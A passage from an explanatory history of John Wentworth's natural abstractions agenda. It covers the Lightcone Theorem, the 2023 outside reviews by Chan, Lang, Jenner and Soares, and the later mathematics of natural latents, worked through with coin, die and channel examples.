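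Wentworth left two main problems open. The first is approximation, since Λ keeps every trace of X(0) that affects X, however faint. He wanted to use the eigenvectors of the sampler's transition matrix, which are patterns that shrink by a fixed factor at each step, and keep only those that shrink slowly. But information measures use logarithms, which diverge as probabilities approach zero. A version based on the logarithms of the transition probabilities avoids this but is harder to carry from one step to the next, and he and Lorell were still working on theorems to justify it.

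The other problem is that Λ is a function over all possible states of the system, so even writing it down is usually impractical. Wentworth proposed choosing large regions at least 2T links apart that together include most of the variables. The log-probability of those regions is then a sum with one term per region. In a three-dimensional grid with gaps of 20 links, cubes 1,000 variables wide would cover about 94% of the system, but cubes 100 wide would cover only 58%. Wentworth called the step from "most variables" to the whole system extremely sketchy. If that step works, a version of the maximum-entropy form follows, with more exceptions than he had wanted in 2022.

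A commenter also pointed out that the theorem lets us draw the regions anywhere, while a theory of natural abstractions should itself determine the boundaries of trees and cars. Wentworth hoped that different choices of regions would give roughly the same Λ. He described Λ as "the whole bag of abstractions" at a certain scale. The theorem doesn't divide Λ into individual concepts, but he said he had a separate account of how to do that.

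### A prize for insensitive functions

In the same month, Wentworth offered money for help with a related problem. In *$500 Bounty/Prize Problem*, Alice wants to teach a baby, Bob, what "apple" means. Here, a meaning is a function that takes the details of a scene and returns whether the word applies. Alice points at random things and says "apple" or something else. Bob hears what she says but can't see all the details she sees, so he has to work out which function she has in mind from incomplete examples.

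Let Y be everything Bob observes. The task is to find how often Alice should use each function so that Y reveals as much as possible about her choice:

maximise Σ P(f) P(Y | f) ln [P(Y | f) / P(Y)]

The sum runs over all functions f and observations Y, and its maximum is called the channel capacity. A function that Bob can't recognise from partial information contributes little to the sum.

*$500 Bounty/Prize Problem* explains that Wentworth wanted to describe functions that are "insensitive" to some of their inputs, especially when there are many inputs. Xor is at the opposite extreme because changing any one input changes the result. If Alice computes the xor of 101 random bits and Bob misses one of them, he can only guess her answer. If she takes the majority value instead, the missing bit matters only when the other 100 are evenly split, which happens about 8% of the time.

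Since 2022 Wentworth had been saying that an abstraction should be recoverable when some of the variables are missing. But he still had no general description of which functions meet that requirement, or of how a mind would find them.

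## The outside reviews of March 2023

Other researchers published two detailed reviews of the agenda in March 2023, two months before the Lightcone Theorem. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner posted *Natural Abstractions* on 16 March, after checking their understanding of the work with Wentworth in person. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) posted a shorter, more personal review on 28 March. Wentworth replied to both and agreed with more of the criticism than he disputed.

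### Nine claims

Wentworth's posts mix theorems, conjectures and intuitions, which readers could easily confuse. Chan, Lang and Jenner therefore separated the Universality Hypothesis, that many minds learn similar abstractions, from the Redundant Information Hypothesis, which is about how to describe those abstractions mathematically. They then broke the two hypotheses down into nine claims, including one about the world in general.

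| Claim | Support in March 2023 |
| --- | --- |
| 0. The universe allows good summaries that are much smaller than the systems they describe | Everyday examples; fairly uncontroversial |
| 1a. Most minds learn parts of the same small body of information | Examples, but no theorem |
| 1b. The abstractions they use are roughly discrete | No theorem |
| 1c. General-purpose minds can learn all of them | Examples, but no theorem |
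| 1d. Humans and machine-learning models both use them | Mixed experimental evidence |
| 2a. Natural abstractions depend only on highly redundant information | Informal arguments |
| 2b. Resampling or minimal latents capture this redundancy | Proof sketches |
| 2c. Most information is not redundant | Examples, but no theorem |
| 2d. The reason is that interactions are local, noisy and chaotic | An informal argument from physics |

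Wentworth guessed that the claims about minds hold for "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures". A commenter complained that the word "most" makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because its defenders can treat any mind with different concepts as an exception.

Claim 1b is easy to overlook. Someone could describe a gear by its speed and temperature, by speed times temperature alone, by speed squared times temperature, or by any of a continuous range of similar concepts. People use the first description, and none of the theorems explains why. A minimal latent for the patches of the gear has to include both speed and temperature. But those two quantities carry the same information as temperature and the product of the two, so the definition doesn't determine which pair is natural. The later definition of natural latents has the same ambiguity, so this gap is still open.

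On claim 2c, the reviewers objected to Wentworth's earlier statement that small summaries were "basically proven". Wentworth replied that he had been overexcited. He had assumed that conserved quantities must be few, because that is common in physics, and he now thought the assumption was arguably false in general. The later definition does limit the size of an abstraction, because if each observable alone determines the latent, the latent can't contain more information than any one observable, but it doesn't show that real systems have such latents.

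### The proofs

Chan proved the Telephone Theorem formally, and his version also covers steps that lose a little information, which Wentworth's written proof had left out. The information about M₀ falls towards a limit, so for any ε there is a point in the chain after which the total remaining loss is less than ε. For any n beyond that point and any k,

I(M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊ₖ) = I(M₀; Mₙ) − I(M₀; Mₙ₊ₖ) < ε

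Someone who has heard Mₙ₊ₖ would therefore learn almost nothing more about the original message from Mₙ, so the probabilities fₙ(Mₙ) and fₙ₊ₖ(Mₙ₊ₖ) are usually close. Chan showed that the sequence converges in probability, meaning that the chance of a term differing from the limit by more than any fixed amount shrinks to zero.

This also clarifies what "deterministic in the limit" means. The appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* (2023), notes that the two functions may differ at every finite step. In the earlier two-bit example, a listener at step 10 assigns a probability of 55.4% to the second bit still being correct, and a listener at step 11 assigns 54.3%. The probabilities keep getting closer but never match. The surviving information also doesn't need to be carried by something that is exactly conserved. In the example of the copied strings, only an average settles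 down. Wentworth had explained this in his original post but left it out of his September 2021 summary, and the reviewers suspected that many readers had missed it.

Lang did the same for the generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem. His version starts from any distribution that splits into factors ψᵢ, each of which involves a small group of variables Nᵢ. If a summary of a few numbers contains everything in X that is relevant to Θ, then

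P(X | Θ) = (1/Z(Θ)) · exp(U(Θ) · Σ gᵢ(X_Nᵢ)) · h(X) · Π ψⱼ(X_Nⱼ | Θ)

The sum covers the ordinary groups, and the product covers the exceptions. Wentworth had stated the result for Bayes nets. Lang's formulation also covers Markov random fields, which are networks whose links have no direction, although some technical conditions still needed clarification.

Wentworth told the reviewers that his proof of the first resampling theorem was incorrect and that the theorem might be false. The theorem says that variables still depend directly only on their neighbours once we know the starting state. His second argument for the maximum-entropy form relied on this theorem, and he now thought there was an 80% chance that the form itself was wrong as stated.

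The link between resampling and distance also seems to need repair, because Wentworth had applied the Telephone Theorem to the distribution given the starting state, which requires that structure. *Natural Abstractions* sketches an argument that avoids the problem. Let f∞ be the information that survives along some sequence of layers. Redrawing one variable affects at most one layer, and the layers beyond it still determine f∞. So f∞ survives resampling and must be a function of the redundant information F. This result is weaker, since it shows that F contains f∞ for every sequence of layers, but not that distant layers are independent given F. The reviewers didn't formalise the argument, and pointed out that it wasn't yet clear in what sense the resampling process converges.

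### Infinite limits, variables and encodings

Chan, Lang and Jenner argued that theorems about infinite distance discard many of the concepts they are supposed to explain. Their example was the speed of a gear, which matters to someone standing a few feet away but is wiped out by noise in another galaxy. They wanted results for intermediate distances, and to know whether levels of abstraction there are separate or blend into one another.

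Wentworth fully agreed and said he had been working on finite approximations for a couple of months. He had kept his proofs sketchy partly because he didn't yet know the right way to handle errors. One of the reviewers thought most of the work still lay ahead, whereas Wentworth's posts suggested that most of it was done. Wentworth answered, "Perhaps your instincts here are better than mine!" and added that the finite case had turned out harder than he expected.

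He already had one unpublished finite result, which the appendix sketches. Given n variables and a target Y, he removes the variables one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal loses the most information about Y. The total loss can't exceed H(Y), so at least one step loses no more than H(Y)/n. If Y has an entropy of 10 bits and there are 1,000 variables, some step loses at most 0.01 bits. At that point, removing any one of the remaining variables would lose no more than this, so what they reveal about Y is highly redundant. The idea was that interesting abstractions might be found at such plateaus, but the variables left at a plateau can also carry no information about Y. If Y is a copy of X1 and is independent of the other variables, the first removal loses all the information and every later one loses nothing.

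From December 2023, natural latents came with error bounds, which answered the complaint about infinite limits. They left the question about levels open.

The reviewers also showed that redundancy depends on how we choose the variables. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line as each other. Physicists describe pairs of particles either by their positions or by their centre of mass and the displacement between them. If we use the positions, redrawing one given the other keeps the particle on the correct side, so the side is redundant information. If we use the centre of mass and displacement, the displacement doesn't reveal the side, so redrawing the centre of mass can move the pair across the line and lose that information.

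Wentworth replied that the local structure of physics strongly favours one way of dividing up the world. He argued that it makes no sense to define variables that mix the states of five distant patches of space, and that an agent's senses won't normally mix them either. How we describe each patch internally doesn't matter. A reviewer was doubtful, since it is perfectly reasonable to describe many particles by their centre of mass and their displacements from it. Many small changes of variables in overlapping neighbourhoods can also add up to one that mixes everything. A physicist in the comments was more sympathetic to Wentworth, because researchers trying to define branches of the quantum wavefunction also use spatial locality to solve a similar problem. Locality seems like a good answer for patches of metal but a less obvious one for governments or ideologies. The later theorems still start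 from a given set of observables, so they don't settle which variables to choose.

Redrawing one variable at a time preserves facts that only two variables share, which Wentworth's relaxed minimal latent had already excluded. If every variable has an identical twin, all the information survives. The reviewers suggested redrawing several variables at once, but that requires choosing how many. Natural latents avoid the problem if the latent must be recoverable from each observable alone.

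The objection about encodings may be the most important for alignment. Mutual information ignores how hard it is to decode information, as Wentworth had acknowledged in the case of encryption. A human and an AI could therefore share a concept by the agenda's measures even if nobody could translate between their versions of it. People who hope that shared concepts will make alignment easier mean concepts that are easy to translate. Wentworth agreed completely and said he had mainly been working on this problem for the past month. Natural latents didn't solve it, because they rely on the same measures.

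### Experiments, precision and existing research

Wentworth had called the natural abstraction hypothesis mainly an empirical claim. Almost two years after he announced the project to test it, Chan, Lang and Jenner could find no major experiment. In April, September and December of 2021, he had seemed optimistic about running some soon. In his 2022 plan, he mentioned two attempts he hadn't written up. In one, he and Jeffery Andrade had tried to calculate abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulation of cells that switch on and off, and had basically failed. The other, a calculation of "local" abstractions in a network that generates images, had worked quite well.

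The reviewers thought that interpretability researchers were already making progress on the question, with mixed results. Different image networks often learn similar features and circuits. But Chughtai, Chan and Nanda had found in 2023 that networks trained to combine elements of mathematical groups learned different representations, even with the same architecture and order of training data.

As an example of a direct test, the appendix proposes an experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in images of 784 pixels each. A researcher would first train a model of how likely each image is, then train a function Λ that compresses the image as far as possible while keeping the pixels independent given Λ. Ideally, Λ would record the digit and the handwriting style. In a companion test, the researcher would repeatedly redraw the pixels one by one and check whether the digit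 and style survive. The reviewers acknowledged that the independence condition alone adds 784 terms to the training objective, and that even a good Λ might store the digit in a form nobody recognises.

Wentworth liked these ideas and mentioned similar small checks he had run on MNIST networks the previous summer. He said he ran experiments when they would help him find the right answers, not to give others impressive proof, and that it was hard to know what an experiment measured for the details he was unsure about. That is a fair reason to delay a large study, but it also explains why outsiders had so little evidence. *Trying to understand John Wentworth’s research agenda*, a later dialogue about one of his funding applications, mentions that he might release products to test his hypotheses. The later results were mostly more theorems, so the criticism still applies.

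The disagreement over precision was partly one of taste. The reviewers argued that exact claims are easier to refute, since one counterexample is enough, while a critic of a vague claim has to refute every reading of it. Wentworth had left the technical details of resampling for a mathematician to clean up, but none had done so. The two theorems that Chan and Lang formalised had by then been public for about a year and a half. Wentworth answered that adding formality before finding the right definitions is a waste of time, and that academics do it mainly to make their work easier to defend. One reviewer admitted having done this in past papers, but still thought more precision would help Wentworth reach true results faster. The failed resampling proof supports the reviewer, since Wentworth had built further arguments on it. Starting with their work on natural latents, Wentworth and Lorell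 stated their results much more exactly.

The reviewers also regretted how little Wentworth had engaged with existing research. One example is the information bottleneck, a method for finding a short representation T of some data X that still predicts a target Y:

minimise I(X; T) − β · I(T; Y)

The number β sets how much longer a summary may be in exchange for one more bit of prediction. Wentworth's 2020 definition didn't allow this tradeoff, so it could require a summary with infinitely many decimal places. Another example is partial information decomposition, which separates what two variables each reveal about a target from what only both together reveal. Wentworth told the reviewers that it wasn't useful to him because it deals with small systems, where he didn't expect any definition of redundancy to have the right properties. His published reply didn't address the general criticism.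 A later reviewer of *Natural Abstractions* added learning theory to the list, because a claim about what all minds learn should account for how much data and computation the learning takes. Wentworth and Lorell eventually connected their work to Quine, but their theorems assume agents who have already learned the probabilities.

### Relevance to alignment

Chan, Lang and Jenner accepted that abstractions matter for alignment but were less sure that the field needs a theory of abstraction first. People did a lot of useful work in probability before anyone had measure theory, its modern foundation, and the same might be true of agents and values. Wentworth thought outsiders would see the need for a theory of abstraction only after repeatedly trying and failing to solve the problems of agency themselves, which may be true but gives a sceptic no way to check his view.

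He also hoped that a good theory would help researchers define terms such as "agency", "search" and "modularity". The reviewers replied that these are more like mathematical concepts than physical ones such as trees, and that the theory covered only physical concepts. A commenter made a similar point about the number three. A rug, a sweater and a bottle of water on the floor are three objects, but nobody can tell that from the rug alone. Later definitions require even more redundancy, so they don't obviously solve this problem.

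The sharpest disagreement was about interpretability. The reviewers saw reverse-engineering as one way to find out what a network's parts represent. Researchers know what the inputs mean, so they can follow the computation and test guesses about the later stages. Wentworth objected that a neural network is already a circuit with known inputs, so if those were enough there would be no interpretability problem. This partly misses the reviewers' point, because they had in mind a computation that someone has already translated into readable steps. His better argument was that the successes were mostly small, simple cases such as edge detectors, and that the approach failed in the later layers of image networks. One of the reviewers agreed, but still didn't see exactly how Wentworth would use a theory of abstractions instead. The reviewer's best guess was that researchers would use it to find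 the parts of a network that are genuine concepts, then identify each from a few examples.

One of the three authors later commented that they stood by the criticisms but regretted not conveying an overall impression more clearly. Wentworth had agreed with much of the review, but this author still found his writing about the agenda "wildly more optimistic" than their own views.

### Nate Soares's review

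Soares was a sympathetic reader because he had worked towards the same goal at MIRI some years earlier. Like Wentworth, he hoped for a theory that would treat everyday concepts much as physics treats the energy of a gas. He had originally wanted to use such a theory to shape the concepts of an alien mind, and he credited Wentworth with the further idea of using it to recognise those concepts. He spent about 36 hours of delayed air travel questioning Wentworth, and also corresponded with him online.

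One claim Soares tested was that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents. Suppose Alice and Bob can each veto any trade. Someone offers a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, then another in which Alice gains $3 and Bob loses $1. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, although accepting both would have left each $2 richer. Soares argued that capable reasoners would take both deals and compensate each other, or sign a contract in advance. Wentworth changed his mind during the conversation. The objection doesn't affect the result that nobody can drain such a committee of money, but it makes the committee a worse model of a highly capable agent.

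Soares then examined the theorem that distant variables become independent given the redundant information F. He found that it requires infinitely many variables, and that the infinite case needn't resemble large finite ones. "There are only finitely many windows!" he objected. He left finding an example as an exercise for the reader, and the trick coins provide one. With any finite number of flips, repeated resampling eventually destroys all information about the coin, so F is empty. One flip still shares information with the rest, approaching 0.53 bits as the number of flips grows. With infinitely many flips, the overall frequency of heads reveals the coin, and redrawing a single flip doesn't change that frequency. F then contains the coin's identity, and given F, one flip shares no information with the rest. Soares considered this flaw fatal to the theorem in its current form, but thought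 someone could probably repair it. Natural latents later did so by allowing small errors.

Soares's criticism of the generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem was more specific. The theorem involves Θ, the information that makes distant things independent, and G, a summary of what the observations reveal about Θ. Wentworth thought that a small Θ would imply a small G. Soares replied that the theorem assumes G, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

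Standard statistics supports Soares. The centre of a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, is a single number, but no summary of fixed size contains everything that a growing list of measurements reveals about it. Wentworth's reading holds if Θ has only a few possible values, because the log odds between those values then form a small summary. Wentworth called the problem "a great big gap" and thanked Soares for finding it. Later work on natural latents did not use the exponential form, so the gap stayed open but mattered less.

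Soares was most exasperated that Wentworth claimed more for his theorems than the mathematics supported. Another commenter, who asked Wentworth about his progress every month or two, hadn't felt misled, since Wentworth always told him that nothing was very robust yet. Soares had heard similar caveats but still thought that Wentworth oversold the results, partly because he didn't understand their limits. Wentworth conceded that he had spoken with Soares when his estimate of how widely the mathematics applied was at a peak, but he doubted that this explained the whole difference.

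Soares remained enthusiastic about the direction of the research, but he expected that any definition loose enough to include windows would allow very many natural abstractions. He also expected a mind's architecture, training and goals to determine which of them it used. He was therefore less hopeful than Wentworth about describing human values in terms of natural abstractions. Later theorems apply to two minds that explain the same observables, so they don't address his doubt about which observables a mind will group together.

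## December 2023 to 2024: natural latents

On 27 December 2023 Wentworth and Lorell published *Natural Latents: The Math*, which defines abstraction with error bounds for finite systems. A natural latent combines two requirements from Wentworth's 2022 work. It must explain everything the observables have in common, as in his work on minimal latents, and keep only the information that remains when any one observable is lost, as in his work on resampling.

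For two observables, Λ is a natural latent within an error ε if it satisfies

Mediation: I(X1; X2 | Λ) ≤ ε

Redundancy: I(Λ; X2 | X1) ≤ ε and I(Λ; X1 | X2) ≤ ε

Mediation means that someone who knows Λ learns almost nothing about one observable from the other. Redundancy means that someone who has seen one observable learns almost nothing more about Λ from the other. Λ can still contain randomness that neither observable determines, so Wentworth and Lorell later called this definition the **stochastic** version.

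Many systems have no good natural latent. If the observables are two flips of a trick coin from the bag, the coin's identity satisfies mediation exactly, but the redundancy error is 0.21 bits, because the second flip reduces the uncertainty about the coin from 0.47 bits to 0.26. That error is large compared with the 0.32 bits of information the two flips share. If each observable is instead a batch of nine flips, the error is below 0.005 bits.

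### The central theorem

The main theorem concerns two latents, Λ and Λ′. Suppose Λ mediates between the observables X1 and X2, Λ′ is redundant across them, and the two latents are related only through the observables. Then Λ screens off Λ′ from the observables, so someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about X1 and X2 from Λ′.

Wentworth and Lorell compare Λ to a pipe between X1 and X2. If both ends contain the same piece of information, it must have gone through the pipe. In a gas, for example, suppose Λ is the temperature and pressure, and Λ′ is whether the temperature is above 50°C. Two distant chunks of gas are nearly independent given Λ, and either chunk reveals Λ′. The theorem then implies that Λ contains everything Λ′ reveals about the chunks, which is true here because Λ includes the temperature.

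They prove the theorem by manipulating Bayes nets. The standard rules for mutual information give a shorter proof, which starts by splitting the quantity we want to bound:

I(Λ′; X1, X2 | Λ) = I(Λ′; X1 | Λ) + I(Λ′; X2 | Λ, X1)

Redundancy limits the last term, because X2 adds almost nothing about Λ′ once we know X1. For the other term, X1 can reveal something about Λ′ by revealing something about X2, which mediation limits, or by adding to what X2 already reveals, which redundancy limits. The errors therefore add up:

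I(Λ′; X1, X2 | Λ) ≤ I(X1; X2 | Λ) + I(Λ′; X1 | X2) + I(Λ′; X2 | X1) + 2 I(Λ; Λ′ | X1, X2)

If the last term is zero and each of the others is at most ε, the total error is at most 3ε.

In the earlier example of a coin flipped in two batches of 1,000, let Λ be the bias and Λ′ the majority result of the first batch. The only error is the 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after seeing the second batch. Wentworth and Lorell's general formula gives a bound of 0.12 bits. They leave tightening the bound to 0.058 bits as an exercise, and the sum above gives that figure directly.

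The last term in the bound accounts for dependence between the two latents that the observables don't explain. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits, let Λ be an unrelated random bit, and let Λ′ be the xor of Λ and X1. Λ′ alone reveals nothing about either observable, so it passes the redundancy test, but Λ and Λ′ together determine X1. To rule this out, Wentworth and Lorell replace Λ with a fresh draw from P(Λ | X1, X2). The new latent has the same joint distribution with the observables as the old one, but is independent of everything else given the observables.

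The theorem implies that a natural latent Λ is both the smallest mediator and the largest redundant latent. It is the smallest mediator because it is redundant, so any other mediator must contain everything Λ reveals about the observables. Wentworth had defined a minimal latent this way in 2022. Λ is the largest redundant latent because it is also a mediator, so it contains everything that any other redundant latent reveals. Conversely, the smallest mediator must be redundant because X1 and X2 are themselves mediators, which was also the reason in 2022.

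### Two batches of die rolls

Suppose someone rolls a die of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 rolls. Given the bias, the batches are independent, so mediation is exact. If the die shows a six about a sixth of the time, the probability of a six can be estimated from either batch alone with a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points.

How natural the bias is depends on which biases are possible. Say the die is either fair or loaded to show a six half the time. A batch will contain about 167 sixes if the die is fair (standard deviation 12) and about 500 if it is loaded (standard deviation 16). The count almost certainly shows whether the die is loaded, so the redundancy error is negligible.

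If the bias can be anything, the second batch always improves the estimate. Doubling the data divides the standard error by √2, a gain of half a bit for each of the five probabilities that can vary independently (they determine the sixth). The redundancy error for the exact bias is therefore about 2.5 bits. More rolls don't reduce this error, because doubling a larger batch gives the same improvement, but they do increase the information the batches share. If all biases are equally likely beforehand, two batches of 1,000 rolls share about 15 bits, and two batches of a million share about 40. So the exact bias is approximately natural only in that its error is small compared with the shared information. This is a weaker claim than "approximately" suggests, since the theorem's errors are measured in bits.

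For more than two observables, the 2023 definition requires only that dropping any one of them loses almost no information about Λ. If each of 1,000 rolls is a separate observable, dropping one loses only about 0.004 bits about the bias. But the theorem's error bound then grows with the number of observables, which Wentworth and Lorell called "somewhat unimpressive". They get the better two-variable bound if either half of the system is enough to estimate Λ.

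The observed frequencies don't work as well as the bias. Given the total number of sixes in both batches, the number in the first batch determines the number in the second, so the batches are far from independent. For a fair coin and two batches of 1,000 flips, this dependence amounts to about 5.5 bits, which is more information than the batches shared before the total was given. Sampling a value for the bias from its probability distribution given all the rolls avoids the problem, because the randomness of the sample hides the exact count. Wentworth and Lorell warn that the most subtle mistakes in using natural latents tend to involve this point.

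### What became of the earlier results

Unlike Wentworth's 2020 definition, the definition of natural latents doesn't involve distance. Distant chunks of a gas, or its states at well-separated times, are just good choices of observables, because whatever they share tends to be redundant.

The conserved quantities of the Telephone Theorem reappear as redundancy. That theorem concerns functions that are always equal for neighbouring messages in a long chain. As Wentworth and Lorell explain, an exactly redundant latent for two observables gives the same kind of equation:

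f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1

They show that an exact natural latent exists if and only if the observables are independent given the value of some constraint like this. The constraint provides the redundancy, and mediation means that the observables share no other information.

The new definition also gives an error at a finite distance, which the Telephone Theorem did not. In the earlier two-bit example, one bit never changes and the other flips with probability 0.1 at each step. If the observables are the original message and the message after n steps, and Λ is the unchanging bit, then redundancy is exact. The mediation error is the information the other bit still carries about its original value, which is 0.53 bits after one step, 0.008 after ten and 0.0001 after twenty. Someone who can tolerate an error of 0.01 bits can therefore use the unchanging bit as Λ after ten steps.

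Wentworth and Lorell still used resampling to construct natural latents, but they now redrew all the observables once, at the same time, each using the old values of the others, rather than redrawing variables one at a time indefinitely. They conjectured that if any natural latent exists, the redrawn observables together form one. In the earlier example of shared and private bits, a single round replaces every private bit and keeps the shared ones. By June 2024 they had proved the conjecture for three or more observables under a stronger redundancy condition, in which any single observable is enough. They left the question open for the weaker condition.

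They also tried to recover the maximum-entropy form, but the obvious proof again relies on the Hammersley-Clifford theorem, which requires every combination of values to be possible. Natural latents need some combinations to be nearly impossible. If one chunk of gas indicates 10°C, another chunk must have almost no chance of indicating 20°C, or the chunks would not be redundant. If every combination is possible, an exact natural latent exists only when the observables are independent, and it then contains no information about them. The maximum-entropy conjecture therefore remained open.

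### Dogs, pistons and magnets

In March 2024 Wentworth and Lorell followed the theorems with a less technical account for people who wanted to use the idea in their own thinking. One of their examples was the general concept of a dog. A single dog isn't enough to reveal the concept, because that dog might have three legs, so they took large random groups of dogs as the observables. Each group gives a decent estimate of what dogs are generally like, and the groups are roughly independent given what dogs are generally like.

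Which variables are natural can depend on the choice of observables, even within one physical system. If two pistons filled with gas push against each other, each piston has its own temperature but both have the same pressure. So pressure alone is natural across the pistons, while pressure and temperature together are natural across the chunks of gas inside one of them. The natural variable can also change as a system changes. In a standard model of a magnet, tiny magnets on a grid tend to line up with their neighbours. When this tendency is weak, distant regions are independent and there is nothing to summarise. When it is strong, most of the magnets point the same way, and that direction becomes the natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell proposed defining phase changes in general as changes in the set of natural variables.

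Wentworth and Lorell gave two reasons for minds to use natural latents. First, a mind with limited memory that doesn't know what it will have to predict should keep the smallest summary of everything that might be relevant. Second, people need to agree on what a word means even though they have seen different examples, so they must be able to recover the same meaning from different samples. Wentworth and Lorell admitted that limited memory doesn't explain the concept of a dog, since the typical dog genome alone takes up about 1.2 gigabytes and nobody remembers it. People seem to organise their thinking around general facts about dogs that they mostly don't know, and Wentworth and Lorell called the reason for this an open research question.

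A commenter on the mathematical post thought mediation was too strict for concepts like "human". Children resemble one another more than they resemble adults, and the same is true of many other groups. For individual humans to be independent given the latent, it would have to describe all of these groups, which is far more than people mean by "human". The objection seems right for individual people. Large random samples avoid some of the difficulty because each sample contains all the common groups, but the latent must then also include the facts about those groups.

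Another commenter pointed out a problem with redundancy when the parts are very small, since no single atom reveals whether it belongs to a dog or a cat. Wentworth agreed that requiring each part to be enough on its own is wrong for most everyday concepts, and that only requiring the rest to be enough when any one part is dropped is too weak. He wanted a condition in between, for example that most random samples of 2% of the atoms are enough to recognise the dog. The simplest version fails because xor codes can hide information so that any 2% of the variables reveal it but a smaller sample reveals nothing. Those codes need enormous variables, so he thought limiting the size of each variable might fix the condition.

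### Two observers who almost agree

The theorems assume that two observers assign exactly the same probabilities to the observables. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, from June 2024, shows what can happen if their probabilities differ slightly.

Imagine a communication channel that carries a million bits. X1 is the input, which is completely random, and X2 is the output. In distribution P₀ the channel works perfectly, so X2 = X1. In distribution Q₀ it is broken, and the output is random and unrelated to the input. The two observers each allow a tiny chance that the other is right:

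P = (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰) P₀ + 2⁻⁵⁰ Q₀

Q = (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰) Q₀ + 2⁻⁵⁰ P₀

The KL divergence between P and Q is about 50 bits in either direction, since about 50 bits of evidence would persuade either observer to switch. That is small for a system with two million bits. But X1, which contains a million bits of information about the channel, is a natural latent under P, while a latent with no information is natural under Q. Each has an error of about a billionth of a bit. So no theorem can guarantee that observers with a small divergence have natural latents with similar amounts of information.

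Several commenters doubted that such a theorem was desirable. One noted that a short scientific paper can decide between two theories of the brain and completely change which concepts researchers use. Another thought that realistic agents would keep the two hypotheses separate, each with its own latent, instead of looking for one latent for the mixture.

The observers can share a latent Λ that equals the message when the input and output match, and "no match" otherwise. Under both P and Q, each end of the channel determines Λ with an error of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits, and mediation is almost perfect. The observers then have the same concept and disagree only about how often the channel fails. So the counterexample rules out a guarantee for every pair of natural latents, but not for well-chosen ones.

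*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* finds something similar for the latents that resampling produces. The two observers still disagree by about a million bits on how much their latents reveal, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the channel. An addendum of 9 July extends this to other distributions, but its bound, which it calls mediocre, grows with the number of observables. The post also suggests replacing the KL divergence with another measure of distance, or assuming that both observers are learning about a single true distribution.

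In August 2024, *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* showed that if a latent is natural over a mixture of distributions, and stays natural when the proportions change, then it is also approximately natural over each distribution separately. The work was motivated by the question of what makes the redness of a marker the same as the redness of a car. The result helps identify a concept that works in several settings, but it doesn't show that two observers will choose that concept. Commenting on Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper, one of the two acknowledged that the theory still had no general guarantee for observers who only approximately agree.

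### The deterministic version

Even observers with identical probabilities can have different stochastic natural latents. If the bias of a coin is a natural latent over two long batches of flips, then the bias together with the rainfall in Honolulu on a particular day in 2033 is also one. Both latents contain the same information about the flips, but nobody could calculate the rainfall from the bias. In an addendum of 12 June 2024, Wentworth and Lorell showed that this problem nearly disappears if the observables together almost determine each latent.

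In July Wentworth built this requirement into the definition. A **deterministic natural latent** satisfies the same mediation condition, but a stronger form of redundancy:

H(Λ | X1) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X2) ≤ ε

Each observable now has to nearly determine Λ. The stochastic condition only required each one to give as much information about Λ as both together. Any latent that meets the new condition also meets the stochastic one, because once X1 is known, X2 can't add more information about Λ than the uncertainty that remains.

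The proof becomes much shorter. Start with the diagram in which Λ has arrows to X1 and X2, and let Λ′ be any latent that each observable nearly determines. Adding a copy of Λ′ below X1 increases the diagram's error by at most H(Λ′ | X1), and adding another below X2 increases it by at most H(Λ′ | X2). Now remove X1 and X2. What remains is Λ with arrows to two copies of Λ′, a diagram whose error is H(Λ′ | Λ), so

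H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X1; X2 | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X1) + H(Λ′ | X2)

In the coin example, the bias therefore leaves at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority result of the first batch. The actual uncertainty is about 0.041 bits, so the bound is reasonably tight.

The main advantage of deterministic natural latents is that they are nearly unique. If Λ and Λ′ are both deterministic natural latents within ε, knowing either one leaves at most 3ε bits of uncertainty about the other. Two observers who find such latents can therefore translate between them almost perfectly, at least in the informational sense. The separate assumption about hidden connections is also unnecessary, because the observables nearly determine the latent and so leave little room for such connections.

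This makes the approach less general. The exact bias of a coin has infinitely many digits, and no finite number of flips can determine them all. We can round the bias, but this creates a tradeoff. The table gives approximate errors for two batches of 1,000 flips, which share about 3.9 bits of information if every bias is equally likely.

| Λ | Mediation error I(X1; X2 given Λ), in bits | Stochastic redundancy error, in bits | Deterministic redundancy error H(Λ given X1), in bits |
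| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact bias | 0 | 0.5 | Infinite |
| Bias rounded to one of 100 equal ranges | Under 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| One of 20 ranges | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| One of 5 ranges | 1.8 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

Rounding the bias finely leaves digits that a batch can't determine, while rounding it coarsely leaves a dependence between the batches that Λ doesn't explain. With 20 ranges, the largest deterministic error is 0.6 bits, slightly worse than the 0.5 bits for the exact bias under the stochastic definition. It became an open conjecture that some deterministic latent always does nearly as well as the best stochastic one.

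Wentworth could also no longer use the resampling construction, because a redrawn latent contains fresh noise that the observables don't determine. With many observables, requiring each one to determine the latent excludes cases that the weaker 2023 condition allows. In the two versions of the later paper, Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with the colour of a bicycle in a picture. In the March 2025 version, they require only that someone can still tell the colour when any one pixel is hidden. In the September version, they require every small patch to reveal it. A picture with a patch that shows only a tyre could pass the weaker test but would fail the stronger one.

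### Ordering a drink

Later in July 2024, Wentworth and Lorell applied the same structure to how two minds divide things into categories. In their example, a customer in a foreign bar points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those. The bartender brings another glass of the same kind, although the one drink could fit many categories. The bartender could have sorted drinks by alcohol content while the customer sorted them by colour.

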